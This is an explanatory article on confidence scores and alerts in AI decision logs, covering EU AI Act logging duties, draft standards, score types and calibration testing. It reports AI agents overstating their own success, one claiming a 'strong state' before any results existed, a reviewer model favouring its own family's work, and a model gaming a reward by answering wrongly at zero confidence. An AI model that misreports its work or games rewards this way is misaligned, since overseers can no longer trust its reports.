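# Confidence scores and risk-situation alerts in AI decision logs: how to check them, and how they lose their meaning in use

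## What a decision log records and what the law asks of it

A decision log is the running record that an AI system produces of its inputs, its outputs, and what people then did with those outputs. Banks, hospitals, employers and public offices use such systems to sort cases. Many systems attach a confidence score to each output, a number between 0 and 1 that is an estimate of the chance that the output is correct or that a stated event occurs. The system may also raise an alert when a score or another signal crosses a set level. Auditors, regulators and managers later treat these scores and alerts as evidence of how well the system works.

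### One log entry

Suppose a public office uses an AI system to check applications for errors that a human should correct. For one (invented) application the log might hold this:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 10:42:07, UTC+1 |
| Input reference | application 20418, form as received |
| Model version | 3.2 |
| Output | send to human review |
| Score | 0.83 |
| Threshold | 0.70 |
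| Alert | yes, score above threshold |
| Reviewer's action | closed without correction, 11:15 |

The time puts events in order, so an auditor can tell whether the reviewer acted before or after the alert. The input reference points to the application, which keeps personal data out of the log, but the entry is nearly useless unless someone keeps the form exactly as the system received it. The log records the model version because an update can change what a score means. A 0.83 from version 3.1 can't be assumed to mean the same as a 0.83 from version 3.2 until someone has compared them. The output is whatever the system produced or did, here a referral to a human.

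The score is the system's estimate of the probability that this application contains an error. The threshold is the score at which the system's treatment of a case changes. Application 20418 would have gone through without human review if its score had been below 0.70. Offices change their thresholds, often to fit the staff they have, so if an entry omits the threshold, an auditor cannot tell a rise in faulty applications from a change in the threshold. A risk-situation alert, or alert for short, is a logged event that marks conditions that could lead to harm. It can concern one case, as here, or the whole system, as when the share of high scores doubles within a week.

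The reviewer's action is the easiest field to read too much into. "Closed without correction" may mean that the application was fine and the alert was wrong, or that the reviewer was in a hurry and missed the error.

Real logs are usually less tidy than the table. The draft international standard for AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists a timestamp, a source identifier, an event code, a payload and a severity level as possible components of an entry. The score and threshold would both go in the payload. The draft's example event types include inference and user override, so application 20418 could produce two or three separate entries, perhaps hours apart, which an auditor would have to join using the input reference. The draft requires logging functions to support this kind of tracing, but only where it is technically feasible and necessary for managing risk.

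The entry does not show whether application 20418 did contain an error. That fact, once established, is the case's outcome label. It might come from a second full check or from an appeal months later, but most applications never get one. The base rate is the share of all applications that contain an error. Alert precision is the share of alerts that prove justified. If 40 of 100 alerts point to real errors, precision is 40%. Missed cases are applications that contain an error but raised no alert.

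An office can estimate alert precision from its alerts alone, since reviewers open those anyway. To estimate the base rate and the number of missed cases, it also needs outcome labels for applications that raised no alert, which reviewers had no reason to open. Precision is therefore the easiest figure to report, but it covers only the cases the system flagged.

### What the AI Act requires

In the European Union, Article 12 of the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires high-risk systems to have such a log built in. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and access to public benefits, and those that form part of products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices. The office's error checker is a borderline case. If the applications are for benefits, the system comes close to an Annex III use. But Article 6(3)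 exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, and a software company could argue that checking forms is such a task. The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people.

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. In the example, the software company is the provider and the office is the deployer.

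Article 12 itself is short. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, a high-risk system must technically allow for the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log must be able to capture events relevant for three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk within the meaning of Article 79(1), or may undergo a substantial modification, which is an unplanned change that affects its compliance or its intended purpose;
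- the provider's post-market monitoring under Article 72;
- the deployer's monitoring of the system in operation under Article 26(5).

Article 79(1) of the AI Act takes the term "presenting a risk" from the EU's general law on market surveillance, Regulation (EU) 2019/1020. Under that regulation, a product presents a risk when it could harm health, safety or other public interests to a degree beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, or in normal or reasonably foreseeable use. The AI Act narrows this to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft European standard on logging, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), repeats the definition and notes that the provider need not have identified the risk before the system went on the market.

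So the legal term describes a product, not an alert on a single application. When a score of 0.83 sends a form to a human, the system is working as intended. An example of a legally relevant situation would be a month in which the system gave low scores to hundreds of faulty applications and people lost benefits as a result. The log might well show fewer alerts than usual that month.

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to check that the system still complies. Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system's operation according to the provider's instructions for use. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow those instructions, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the system.

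Article 12 mentions neither confidence scores nor thresholds. Its most specific paragraph covers remote biometric identification, the recognition of people at a distance by face or similar features. Logs for these systems must record at least the period of each use, the reference database, the input data that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The list does not include the strength of the match. A provider may decide that scores are relevant to the three purposes, and they seem clearly relevant for a system that sorts cases by score. But that decision is the provider's, and the article sets no quality standard for the scores.

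Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to such a standard. It requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and keep it consistently over their life cycle, and providers to declare the accuracy levels and relevant metrics in the instructions for use. It does not specify which metric to use, and the most familiar one, the share of correct outputs, can be high even for a useless system. If 5% of applications contain an error, a system that flags nothing is right 95% of the time. A high share of correct outputs also does not show that the scores are calibrated, meaning that they agree with how often the event occurs. A provider could therefore declare a true accuracy figure, and the office could log every score, without anyone having compared the scores with outcomes.

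Retention is another weak point. Under Articles 19 and 26(6), providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. Article 18 requires the provider to keep the technical documentation for ten years. The declared accuracy can therefore remain on file long after the logs needed to check it have been deleted. If an office deletes its logs after six months and an applicant wins an appeal after eight, the office has an outcome label but no score to compare it with. For systems where the harm from an identified hazardous situation is irreversible, the CEN draft is stricter and requires retention until the harm can be identified and attributed.

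None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The regulation cites the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same new dates. The regulation also requires the Commission to issue guidance on post-market monitoring plans, with a template, by 2 September 2027.

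Systems already in use before the start date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. An office that installs its error checker before December 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before the logging duty applies.

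### Two draft standards

The Act leaves the detail of logging to voluntary technical standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission reviews a finished standard against the Act and, if it finds the standard adequate, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities start by assuming that it meets the corresponding legal requirement.

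Two draft standards deal with logging. ISO/IEC 24970 sets out common capabilities for logging events in any AI system, anywhere. The CEN draft, prEN 18229-1, incorporates that text by reference and ties logging to the purposes of Article 12. *Two standards, one architecture* (Adam Leon Smith, 2026) describes this division of labour as deliberate, with the international standard providing the technical specification and the European one providing the link to EU law.

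The draft standard ISO/IEC 24970 groups the triggers for logging under operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Operational triggers include software errors, user requests and outlier inputs, which in the office might be an application that lists fourteen dependants. Automated monitoring covers attacks, unwanted bias, model drift and inputs from outside the domain the system was built for, such as a form for a benefit that was not in the training data. Model drift is a change after testing in the inputs, the outcomes or the relation between them. Human oversight covers interventions such as a reviewer's override. The draft also mentions conditional logging, for example logging that starts only when a value violates a threshold.

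Auditors should be somewhat wary of logs that record scores only under certain conditions. A log that records only scores above 0.70 contains every alert but none of the cases below that threshold, so nobody can use it to look for missed cases. The draft makes risk the main basis for choosing which events to log, and it requires the technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria. An auditor should read that justification early, because the criteria determine what the log can be used to check.

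The CEN draft defines an event broadly, as a change of state or of circumstances, including an expected change that fails to occur. An alert that no reviewer opened is therefore an event, and so is a week without alerts in an office that normally has dozens. The draft's examples of events include changes in the accuracy of the system's predictions. Unlike a change in a sensor reading, a fall in accuracy becomes visible only when someone obtains outcome labels and compares them with the outputs, so a system cannot log it unless an organisation has arranged for that work.

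*EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association VDE, gives an idea of the entries the ISO/IEC draft covers: error codes and messages, severity levels, retries, fallbacks, escalation steps, timestamps and component identifiers. Most of these terms describe software faults, where an error is a failed operation, so a wrong decision that the system delivers on time with a confidence score of 0.9 generates no error code.

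Both texts were still under development in 2026. The vote on the ISO/IEC draft ran from 18 November 2025 to 10 February 2026, and Smith reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June. DIN, the German standards body, already uses the number ISO/IEC 24970:2026 on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), but offers only the 2025 draft for sale. CEN's draft went out on 28 May 2026 for enquiry, the round in which national bodies comment and vote, and publication is planned for 30 May 2027.

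That plan leaves only about six months for the Commission's review before the Annex III duties begin. As an exceptional measure to save time, under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a positive enquiry result can replace the formal vote, and comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version. A defect found in the logging standard during the enquiry could therefore remain in the text that providers first follow.

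The ISO/IEC draft requires logging functions to produce logs that accurately represent the events, and its account of logging includes checks for missing data and tampering. The CEN draft defines traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from the logs to verify that it ran as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. The entry for application 20418 can pass all these tests, because version 3.2 did run at 10:42 and compute 0.83, and nobody has changed the entry since.

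But the tests check how the score was recorded, while the office relies on the score being accurate. A second office's system might also log a score of 0.83 for many of its applications. In the first office, 83 of every 100 such applications might turn out to contain an error, and in the second, 30. Both logs could be complete and unaltered, and an auditor could not tell from them which office was which without someone checking the applications.

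## Finding out what a logged confidence score stands for

Anyone checking the two offices' scores of 0.83 against the applications first needs to know which event the number refers to and whether it is a probability. Software logs at least seven quantities under names such as "confidence" or "score". Most run from 0 to 1, so they look alike in a log.

### Scores a model computes for its own output

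A classifier sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. Its last layer produces a raw number for every class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here z_i is the logit of class i and K is the number of classes. The usual confidence score is the largest p. If the office's system computes a logit of 1.6 for "error" and 0 for "no error", the score for "error" is 0.83.

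That score estimates the chance that the named class is right, assuming that one of the listed classes is. The formula uses only the differences between logits, so logits of −3.0 and −4.6 also give 0.83. If an applicant uploads a holiday photo by mistake, the system still produces two numbers that add up to 1. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026), a guide to a model discussed below, recommends adding an "other" option for this reason. A top score of 0.90 for "no error" means a 0.10 chance of an error, so a log that keeps the top score but drops the class mixes chances of an error with chances of no error.

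Nothing in the formula ensures that predictions scored 0.83 are correct 83% of the time. *Probability Calibration*, a documentation page for the machine-learning framework Ludwig, describes many neural networks as overconfident by default. Koohestani et al. (2025), who study AI coding tools, use "model confidence" for the internal scores a model assigns to its predictions, and treat calibration as a separate matter.

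Language models produce a similar number for each token, a word or piece of a word. Before writing a token, the model computes a probability for every possible next one, and some programming interfaces return the logarithms of the chosen tokens' probabilities. Their sum is the log-probability that the model writes exactly these tokens after this prompt.

The probability that a model generates a text can be very different from the probability that the text is true. "The form lacks a signature" and "There is no signature on the form" make the same claim, but the model splits its probability between them. A text's probability also falls with length, so twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give a text probability of only 0.36. Developers often average over the tokens to remove this effect, but the average is no longer the probability of any event. A one-word answer avoids both problems,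 but *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026) points out that how likely a model is to write "yes" does not show how likely "yes" is to be correct.

A token-based score can still be useful for ranking, although a model update may undo that. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, carry out multi-step tasks as an agent, and measured how well various signals ranked steps from successful runs above steps from failed ones. The measure was AUROC, on which 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. Before further training, the concentration of the model's token probabilities predicted success better than its stated confidence did. After training, the same signal scored 0.40 in a set of text games and 0.43 on a simulated shopping site, which means the probabilities tended to be more concentrated on steps from failed runs.

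The third kind is stated confidence. A developer instructs the model to end its answer with a figure such as "confidence: 90", and software copies the figure into the log. The model generates those digits in the same way as the rest of the answer. Hume (2026) points out in *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* that the probability of writing "90% confident" does not establish a 90% probability of being right. The figure refers to whatever event the prompt asked about, if the prompt was specific enough. A related method is to ask the model in a second step whether its answer is correct. The result may differ from the first figure, so the two need different names in a log.

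Confidence expressed in words is even harder to check. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research tasks, quotes one agent as saying its "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average return was about 17, against 3,395 for the baseline it was trying to beat. The agent made such remarks after changing code or launching a job, before it had any results. Subtler versions of this appeared in many of the test's runs.

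### Scores that come from a comparison

Measuring agreement among samples requires no access to the model's internals. The system asks the same question ten times with some randomness in the generation, and if eight answers match, it logs 0.8. This score estimates how likely another run is to give the same answer. A misunderstanding that the model repeats every time therefore scores 1.0, and turning down the randomness raises the score without improving the answers. Ten samples also allow at most ten different scores, which is too few for fine distinctions.

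Agreement between different models is not much more reliable. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked three leading models to predict, before any work began, whether an agent built on the same model would solve each of 100 programming tasks. All three made the same prediction for 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

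Similarity scores are the easiest to mistake for probabilities. A face-matching system converts each photograph into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. A similarity of 0.8 is a position on the developer's scale, not an 80% chance that the photographs show the same person. That chance depends on how often photographs of different people reach 0.8 and on how many such pairs the system compares.

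Suppose two photographs of different people score 0.8 or more once in 10,000 comparisons, and two of the same person do so 95% of the time. At a passport gate, where nearly every traveller is the person in the passport, a score of 0.8 or more makes a match almost certain. Now suppose an investigator runs one photograph against a database of 100,000 people. About 10 strangers will score 0.8 or more, so any one hit has less than a 10% chance of being right if the database contains the person in the photograph, and no chance if it doesn't.

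An anomaly score measures how unusual an input is compared with reference data, for example by its distance from the most similar earlier cases. The application with fourteen dependants would score high even if every line were true, while an ordinary-looking form with a false income would score low. Some systems report the score as a percentile, so a value of 0.97 means the case is more unusual than 97% of the reference data. As long as new cases resemble that data, about 3% of them will score above 0.97, regardless of how many errors they contain.

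Finally, a second model can read the first model's output and grade it. The score then represents this grader's approval of the output under the instructions it was given. Kaddour and colleagues had the same model assess a proposed software fix twice. It gave an 85% chance that the fix was correct when asked to review it, but when told to look for bugs, it found that the program would still omit the new field and gave 25%. The fix failed. The score also depends on which model does the grading. The GPT reviewer rated fixes by its own model 23 percentage points higher than fixes from other model families.

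A grader may also log two numbers. The Creativity Byte's *Can You Trust AI Scores?* (2026) describes Ocsai, which scores the originality of written responses and adds a figure from 0 to 1 for how far to trust each score. If the log has only one "score" column, a reader can't tell a low grade given with high confidence from a high grade given with low confidence, though the two call for different responses.

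### How well calibrated current models and agents are

The weakest results in recent work come from agents that estimate their own success. Kaddour and colleagues tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding programming jobs that typically require changes to several files. One agent wrote the fixes, and a separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at several points along the way.

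| Model | Tasks solved | Estimate 25% of the way through | Halfway | 75% of the way through | Estimate for the finished fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Every estimate for a finished fix was more than 30 points too high. The average estimates for tasks that succeeded and tasks that failed stayed within 5 points of each other throughout, so the fall in the estimates during the work is not evidence of growing insight. Claude's estimate passed the true success rate as it fell, and someone who sampled the log at that moment could have found a reasonable match between average confidence and average success by coincidence.

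The estimates also ranked the finished fixes poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58. The instruction to look for bugs cut the calibration error (the average gap between scores and observed frequencies) from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, but it lowered the estimates for good and bad fixes almost equally. A simple statistical correction of the original estimates cut the error to 0.01. The correction can't improve the ranking, so the corrected scores would mostly be near 35%. They would be right on average but of little help in choosing which fixes to review.

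A hundred tasks is a small sample, and all of them are of one difficult type. Rafe and Das tested newer models on much easier questions. They asked the models whether police reports of Texas road crashes stated certain facts, such as that a driver was tired or that an animal was involved. Human coders answered the same questions for 400 reports, which gave 2,416 usable judgments. The language models could reason freely before stating a probability for each fact.

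OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol had a calibration error of 0.0027, which is close to perfect. Anthropic's claude-fable-5-1 had an error of 0.0282, which is as large as the base rate, since the facts were true in only 2.7% of cases. The Claude model was still more accurate at finding facts. It found 98% of the true ones, compared with 81% for the GPT model, at similar precision, so an office that chose its model by accuracy would have ended up with the worse probabilities.

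Both results probably make the models look somewhat better than they are, because Rafe and Das left out the roughly 50 cases where the coders disagreed or found the report unclear. Even so, stated confidence can evidently be very good on a narrow reading task. The agent results give no reason to expect it to be as good when a model judges a long piece of its own work.

### Training for calibrated confidence

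Training can damage calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the model's answer probabilities on a multiple-choice exam were well calibrated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and less so afterwards. GPT-4 is now mainly of historical interest, but later work has proposed a cause for this decline that applies more widely.

MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, a news article from the university, explains that the reinforcement learning behind many reasoning models rewards a right answer and penalises a wrong one, with nothing in between, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful solution. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues, 2025) makes a related argument about the benchmarks that developers compete on, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer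 or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is therefore worth 0.1 points on average, more than the zero for "I don't know".

Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses three points. A model then gains on average by answering only if its probability of being right is above t. This addresses guessing, which is not quite the same fault as overconfidence. A model could guess and truthfully add that it is "10% sure". Ordinary grading ignores that figure, so training does not push the model to make it accurate.

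Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, put the figure itself into the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the reward as

R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. If the answer has a true probability p of being correct, the average reward works out at p² − (q − p)². The second part is smallest when q equals p, so the honest figure pays best. The first part grows with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

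A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence scores, but it can make hard questions not worth attempting. With natural logarithms, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns about −0.31 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns exactly 0. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained with the logarithmic penalty on a toy task learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time, resulting in a calibration error of 0.00 and an accuracy of 0%. With the Brier penalty, the model reached 34.4% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.02. A provider that reports only a calibration error could, in principle, be describing a model that gets every answer wrong.

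Hathidara extended this approach to agents, comparing the confidence at every step with whether the whole task eventually succeeded. The usual training target is whether the current answer or step is correct. In a simulated household environment, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without harming task success. The ranking of early steps, measured by AUROC, improved by 0.05 to 0.10. A control rewarded only for formatting the confidence figure correctly improved by 0.02, which could be chance.

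The gain has limits that matter for alerts based on such scores. In separate tests on recorded runs, a crude predictor that used only the step number and output length ranked steps better than the trained confidence in two of three environments. In the live tests, the trained agent's confidence identified from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but did much less to separate good attempts from bad ones at the same task. An alert based on it would mostly flag difficult types of case and would often miss an ordinary case in which the agent had gone wrong.

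### Jev, a model sold on its confidence scores

In mid-September 2026, the start-up TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that generates no text. A developer sends it some data and a set of questions with fixed answer options, and Jev returns a probability for each option. In the launch post, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, the founder, Almeida (2026), promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with all answers and calls the training method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions. TypeSafe has not published the research behind it. Hume, who sent Jev 10,000 requests to infer its design, thinks it reads the probabilities directly from a language model's internal representations.

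The launch post also explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property than calibration. A model that is right 50% of the time at a score of 0.8 and 60% of the time at 0.9 fits that description but is badly overconfident.

Log readers could also mistake Jev's "confidence" for the probability of the option it chose. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction*, Jev answers a yes-or-no question with a single number from 0 to 1, but for a choice among options it returns the probabilities and a separate field called "confidence". AI Engineer's conference page *Jev CEO* (2026) says this field summarises how concentrated the probabilities are. *Jev 図解ガイド*, an unofficial Japanese guide, reproduces TypeSafe's own example, in which Jev assigns a customer's message to the technical team. The probabilities are 0.840 for the technical team, 0.159 for billing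 and 0.001 for sales, and the "confidence" is 0.596.

So the field named "confidence" is not the estimated chance that the answer is right. It may be based on entropy, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is. Dividing the entropy by its maximum and subtracting the result from one gives 0.594 here. Whatever the formula, software with a threshold of 0.70 would pass this message if it used the probability and stop it if it used the "confidence".

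Independent tests of Jev's probabilities have found errors in opposite directions. On the Texas crash reports, Rafe and Das found that Jev's average score was 4.8%, against a true rate of 2.7%, with a calibration error of 0.0231. Its scores were also underconfident, staying too close to the middle of the scale. In *Jev calibration, tested on 1,232 banking support messages*, a report on a software company's blog, Islam (2026) found that Jev was overconfident when choosing among 77 possible customer requests. It was right 79.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 88.1%. Answers with a confidence of 1.0 were right 97.5% of the time, but those between 0.6 and 0.7 were right only 44% of the time.

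Islam also quotes a stress test from a software forum in which Jev predicted 400 rolls of a fair die. It predicted a 1 every time, with an average probability of 82.9%, and was right 19% of the time. The test shows that Jev can return a high probability when the input contains no information about the outcome.

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) offers the best explanation for the conflicting results, which is that calibration depends on the user's data as well as on the model. Two companies that send the same message with the same question get the same probability from Jev, even if such messages are mostly spam at one company and mostly genuine at the other. The title overstates the point a little, since Jev could happen to be calibrated for one of them. But no developer can promise calibration on data it has never seen, and the same is true for any other model sold for general use.

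Rounding also makes scores for rare events too high. Jev's answers to the yes-or-no questions about crash reports came in steps of 0.01, and none of its 2.4 million answers was lower than 0.01. For an event that occurs in 0.2% of cases, even that minimum is five times too high. Rafe and Das found that when Jev's scores are added up to estimate how many reports mention pregnancy, which few do, 80% of the total comes from reports with the minimum score, so the estimate mostly reflects rounding.

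### What to log beside the score

The log entry for application 20418 already contained the score, the model version and the threshold. A few more details would let someone check the score later:

| Field | Recorded value |
|---|---|
| Event | application contains at least one error that a full review would correct |
| Method | softmax probability of the class "error", two classes |
| Model version | 3.2, as returned by the system |
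| Recalibration | none |
| Score | 0.83 |
| Threshold | 0.70, compared with the score above |
| Origin of score | computed |

The event that a confidence score refers to has to be specific enough for a reviewer to decide whether it happened. "Confidence in the output" is too vague. For an agent, the log entry must also show whether the score applies to the current step or the whole task, because a step can be correct in a task that later fails.

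The method includes everything that can change the score while the case stays the same. For a classifier, that is the list of classes. For stated confidence or a grade from a second model, it is the exact prompt, because changing the instructions moved one estimate from 85% to 25%. For an agreement score, it is the number of samples and the randomness setting, and for a similarity score, it is the size of the database. Most of these rarely change, so the log can refer to a stored configuration as long as somebody keeps every old version.

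A version field is useful only if it identifies one version. TypeSafe's quick-start example requests the model "jev-latest", a name that will point to a different model after each update. The tests above used version 1.13, and version 1.14 has since appeared. Rafe and Das requested a fixed version and also recorded the version that the service reported with every answer, to detect any unannounced change. If the office recalibrates its scores (adjusts them to match observed frequencies), it should give each adjustment its own version number and log the score before and after. Otherwise it may be unclear whether a jump in the scores came from the applications, the model or the adjustment. The threshold entry should also state which number the threshold applies to, as the Jev example shows.

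Developers are most likely to leave out the last field. When a model fails to supply a score, software often fills in a default that looks like an ordinary score in the log. Hathidara's system entered 0.5 whenever the confidence figure was missing or malformed. On the shopping tasks, only 8% of the untrained model's outputs contained a valid figure, so more than nine in ten of its scores were defaults. In the office, a default of 0.5 would fall below the threshold of 0.70, so every application with a missing or malformed score would go through without human review. A calibration test might not reveal the problem, because the 0.5 scores would look well calibrated if about half of those applications happened to contain an error.

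## Testing whether the scores are calibrated

Once the log records which event a score refers to and how the system computed it, someone can compare the scores with what actually happened. Scores are calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

for every value s that the system logs. S is the score, and Y is the outcome label, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. In the office, Y = 1 means that a full review would correct at least one error in the application. So 83% of all applications with a score of 0.83 should contain such an error. The definition concerns groups of cases, and the outcome of application 20418 alone can neither confirm nor refute its score.

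### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Suppose that 4.3% of applications contain an error and a system logs a score of 0.043 for every application. Its scores are perfectly calibrated, but it is useless for deciding which applications to review, like the earlier system that flagged nothing and was right 95% of the time. Its AUROC, the chance that a random faulty application scores higher than a random faultless one (ties count half), is 0.5.

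The reverse also happens, and a ranking measure cannot detect it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that dividing every probability from a cancer model by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even very high-risk patients would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk tested on 2 million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well. Anyone choosing by AUROC would have picked the second, which scored 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated the risk. At the usual risk threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for the first.

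### Building the reliability table

The analyst first joins each logged score to the outcome label of the same application, then removes default scores and applications without a label. Counting unlabeled applications as free of errors would make the scores look too high. Each model version needs its own comparison.

A calibration test also has to account for related cases. If one tax adviser submits 40 applications with the same mistake, they are closer to one observation than to 40. Rafe and Das had up to 16 judgments from a single crash report, so they resampled whole reports to estimate the uncertainty of their results.

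Next, the analyst sorts the cases into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its cases in which the event occurred. In the office's invented data for one month, reviewers checked all 10,000 applications, which they don't usually do. The scores fall into six groups, and to simplify the arithmetic, the example assigns each application its group's average score.

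| Raw score | Applications | Errors expected from the scores | Errors found | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8,000 | 160 | 80 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 0.30 | 500 | 150 | 75 | 15% | 0.15 |
| 0.55 | 300 | 165 | 90 | 30% | 0.25 |
| 0.85 | 150 | 127.5 | 90 | 60% | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 49 | 45 | 90% | 0.08 |
| All | 10,000 | 751.5 | 430 | 4.3% | |

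Application 20418, which scored 0.83, is in the fifth group, where 60% of applications contained an error. The scores rank applications fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86, but they are too high in every group.

A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, puts the table's scores on the horizontal axis and its observed rates on the vertical axis. Calibrated scores lie on the diagonal, but all six points here lie below it. In their 2024 guidance, Van Calster and colleagues call the plot, with confidence intervals, the key tool for assessing calibration. One reason is that a single summary figure does not show whether a model overestimates in one range and underestimates in another.

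### Averages, intercept and slope

The simplest summary is the ratio of observed to expected errors. The scores add up to 751.5 expected errors, and reviewers found 430, so the ratio is 0.57. A ratio below 1 means that the scores are too high on average. The 2024 guidance reports a ratio of 1.23 for a well-known ovarian cancer model, so there were 23% more cancers than the model predicted, even though its AUROC was 0.91.

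Totals can agree by accident, when scores that are too high in one range make up for scores that are too low in another. A common next step is to fit a line to the log-odds, where logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)):

logit P(Y = 1) = a + b · logit(s)

Calibrated scores give an intercept a of 0 and a slope b of 1. A slope above 1, such as Jev's 1.63 on the crash reports, means that the scores stay too close to the middle. A slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. A heart disease model that Van Calster and colleagues describe in the 2019 article had a slope of 0.63 when doctors in Innsbruck tested it on new patients. Slopes that low often come from overfitting, where a model has learned random noise in its training data.

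For the office, the fit gives a = −1.05 and b = 0.89. The scores are slightly too extreme, but the main problem is that they are too high overall. A raw score of 0.5, whose log-odds are 0, corresponds to an error rate of about 26%.

Intercepts from different reports may not be comparable. Van Calster and colleagues fix the slope at 1 when they estimate the intercept, which gives −0.92 for the office. They also read a positive intercept as underestimated risk, while *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model*, a study of a hospital system, describes it as overestimated risk. Comparing the average score with the base rate shows whether the scores are too high or too low overall.

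An intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 don't guarantee that the points follow the diagonal, because a straight line can't represent every pattern of error.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

The calibration error condenses the table into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |average score in group g − observed rate in group g|

where n_g is the number of cases in the group and N the total. For the office it is 0.032, which would look respectable in a provider's documentation. But 80% of the applications are in the lowest group, where the gap is only 0.01. Among the 500 applications with the highest scores, the calibration error is 0.23. These are the cases a reviewer is most likely to see, so an office should ask for the figure in that range as well as the overall one.

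A small gap can also matter at the bottom of the scale. In the lowest group the score is twice the true rate, so someone who used the scores to estimate the number of undetected errors there would get 160 instead of the actual 80.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between score and outcome, (s − y)², so lower is better. It separates into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

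Reliability is the average squared gap between scores and observed rates. Resolution measures how much the groups' observed rates differ from the base rate, so it is higher when the system is better at telling cases apart. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate, which the system can't affect. The split is exact when all cases in a group have the same score.

| System | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
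|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.0043 | 0.0118 | 0.0412 | 0.0337 |
| 0.043 for every application | 0 | 0 | 0.0412 | 0.0412 |
| Scores equal to the observed rates | 0 | 0.0118 | 0.0412 | 0.0294 |

The raw scores do better on the Brier score than the constant score does, although only the constant is calibrated. That order seems right, since the constant is useless, but it means a good Brier score is not evidence of calibration. *A Personalized Predictive Model that Jointly Optimizes Discrimination and Calibration* (2024) warns that the Brier score may favour a miscalibrated model with strong ranking over a better calibrated one with average ranking, and recommends assessing calibration and ranking separately.

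In Rafe and Das's comparison of language models, the Claude model was less well calibrated than the GPT model but had the better Brier score, 0.0025 against 0.0056. An office that wants to estimate the number of cases by adding up scores would still do better with the GPT model.

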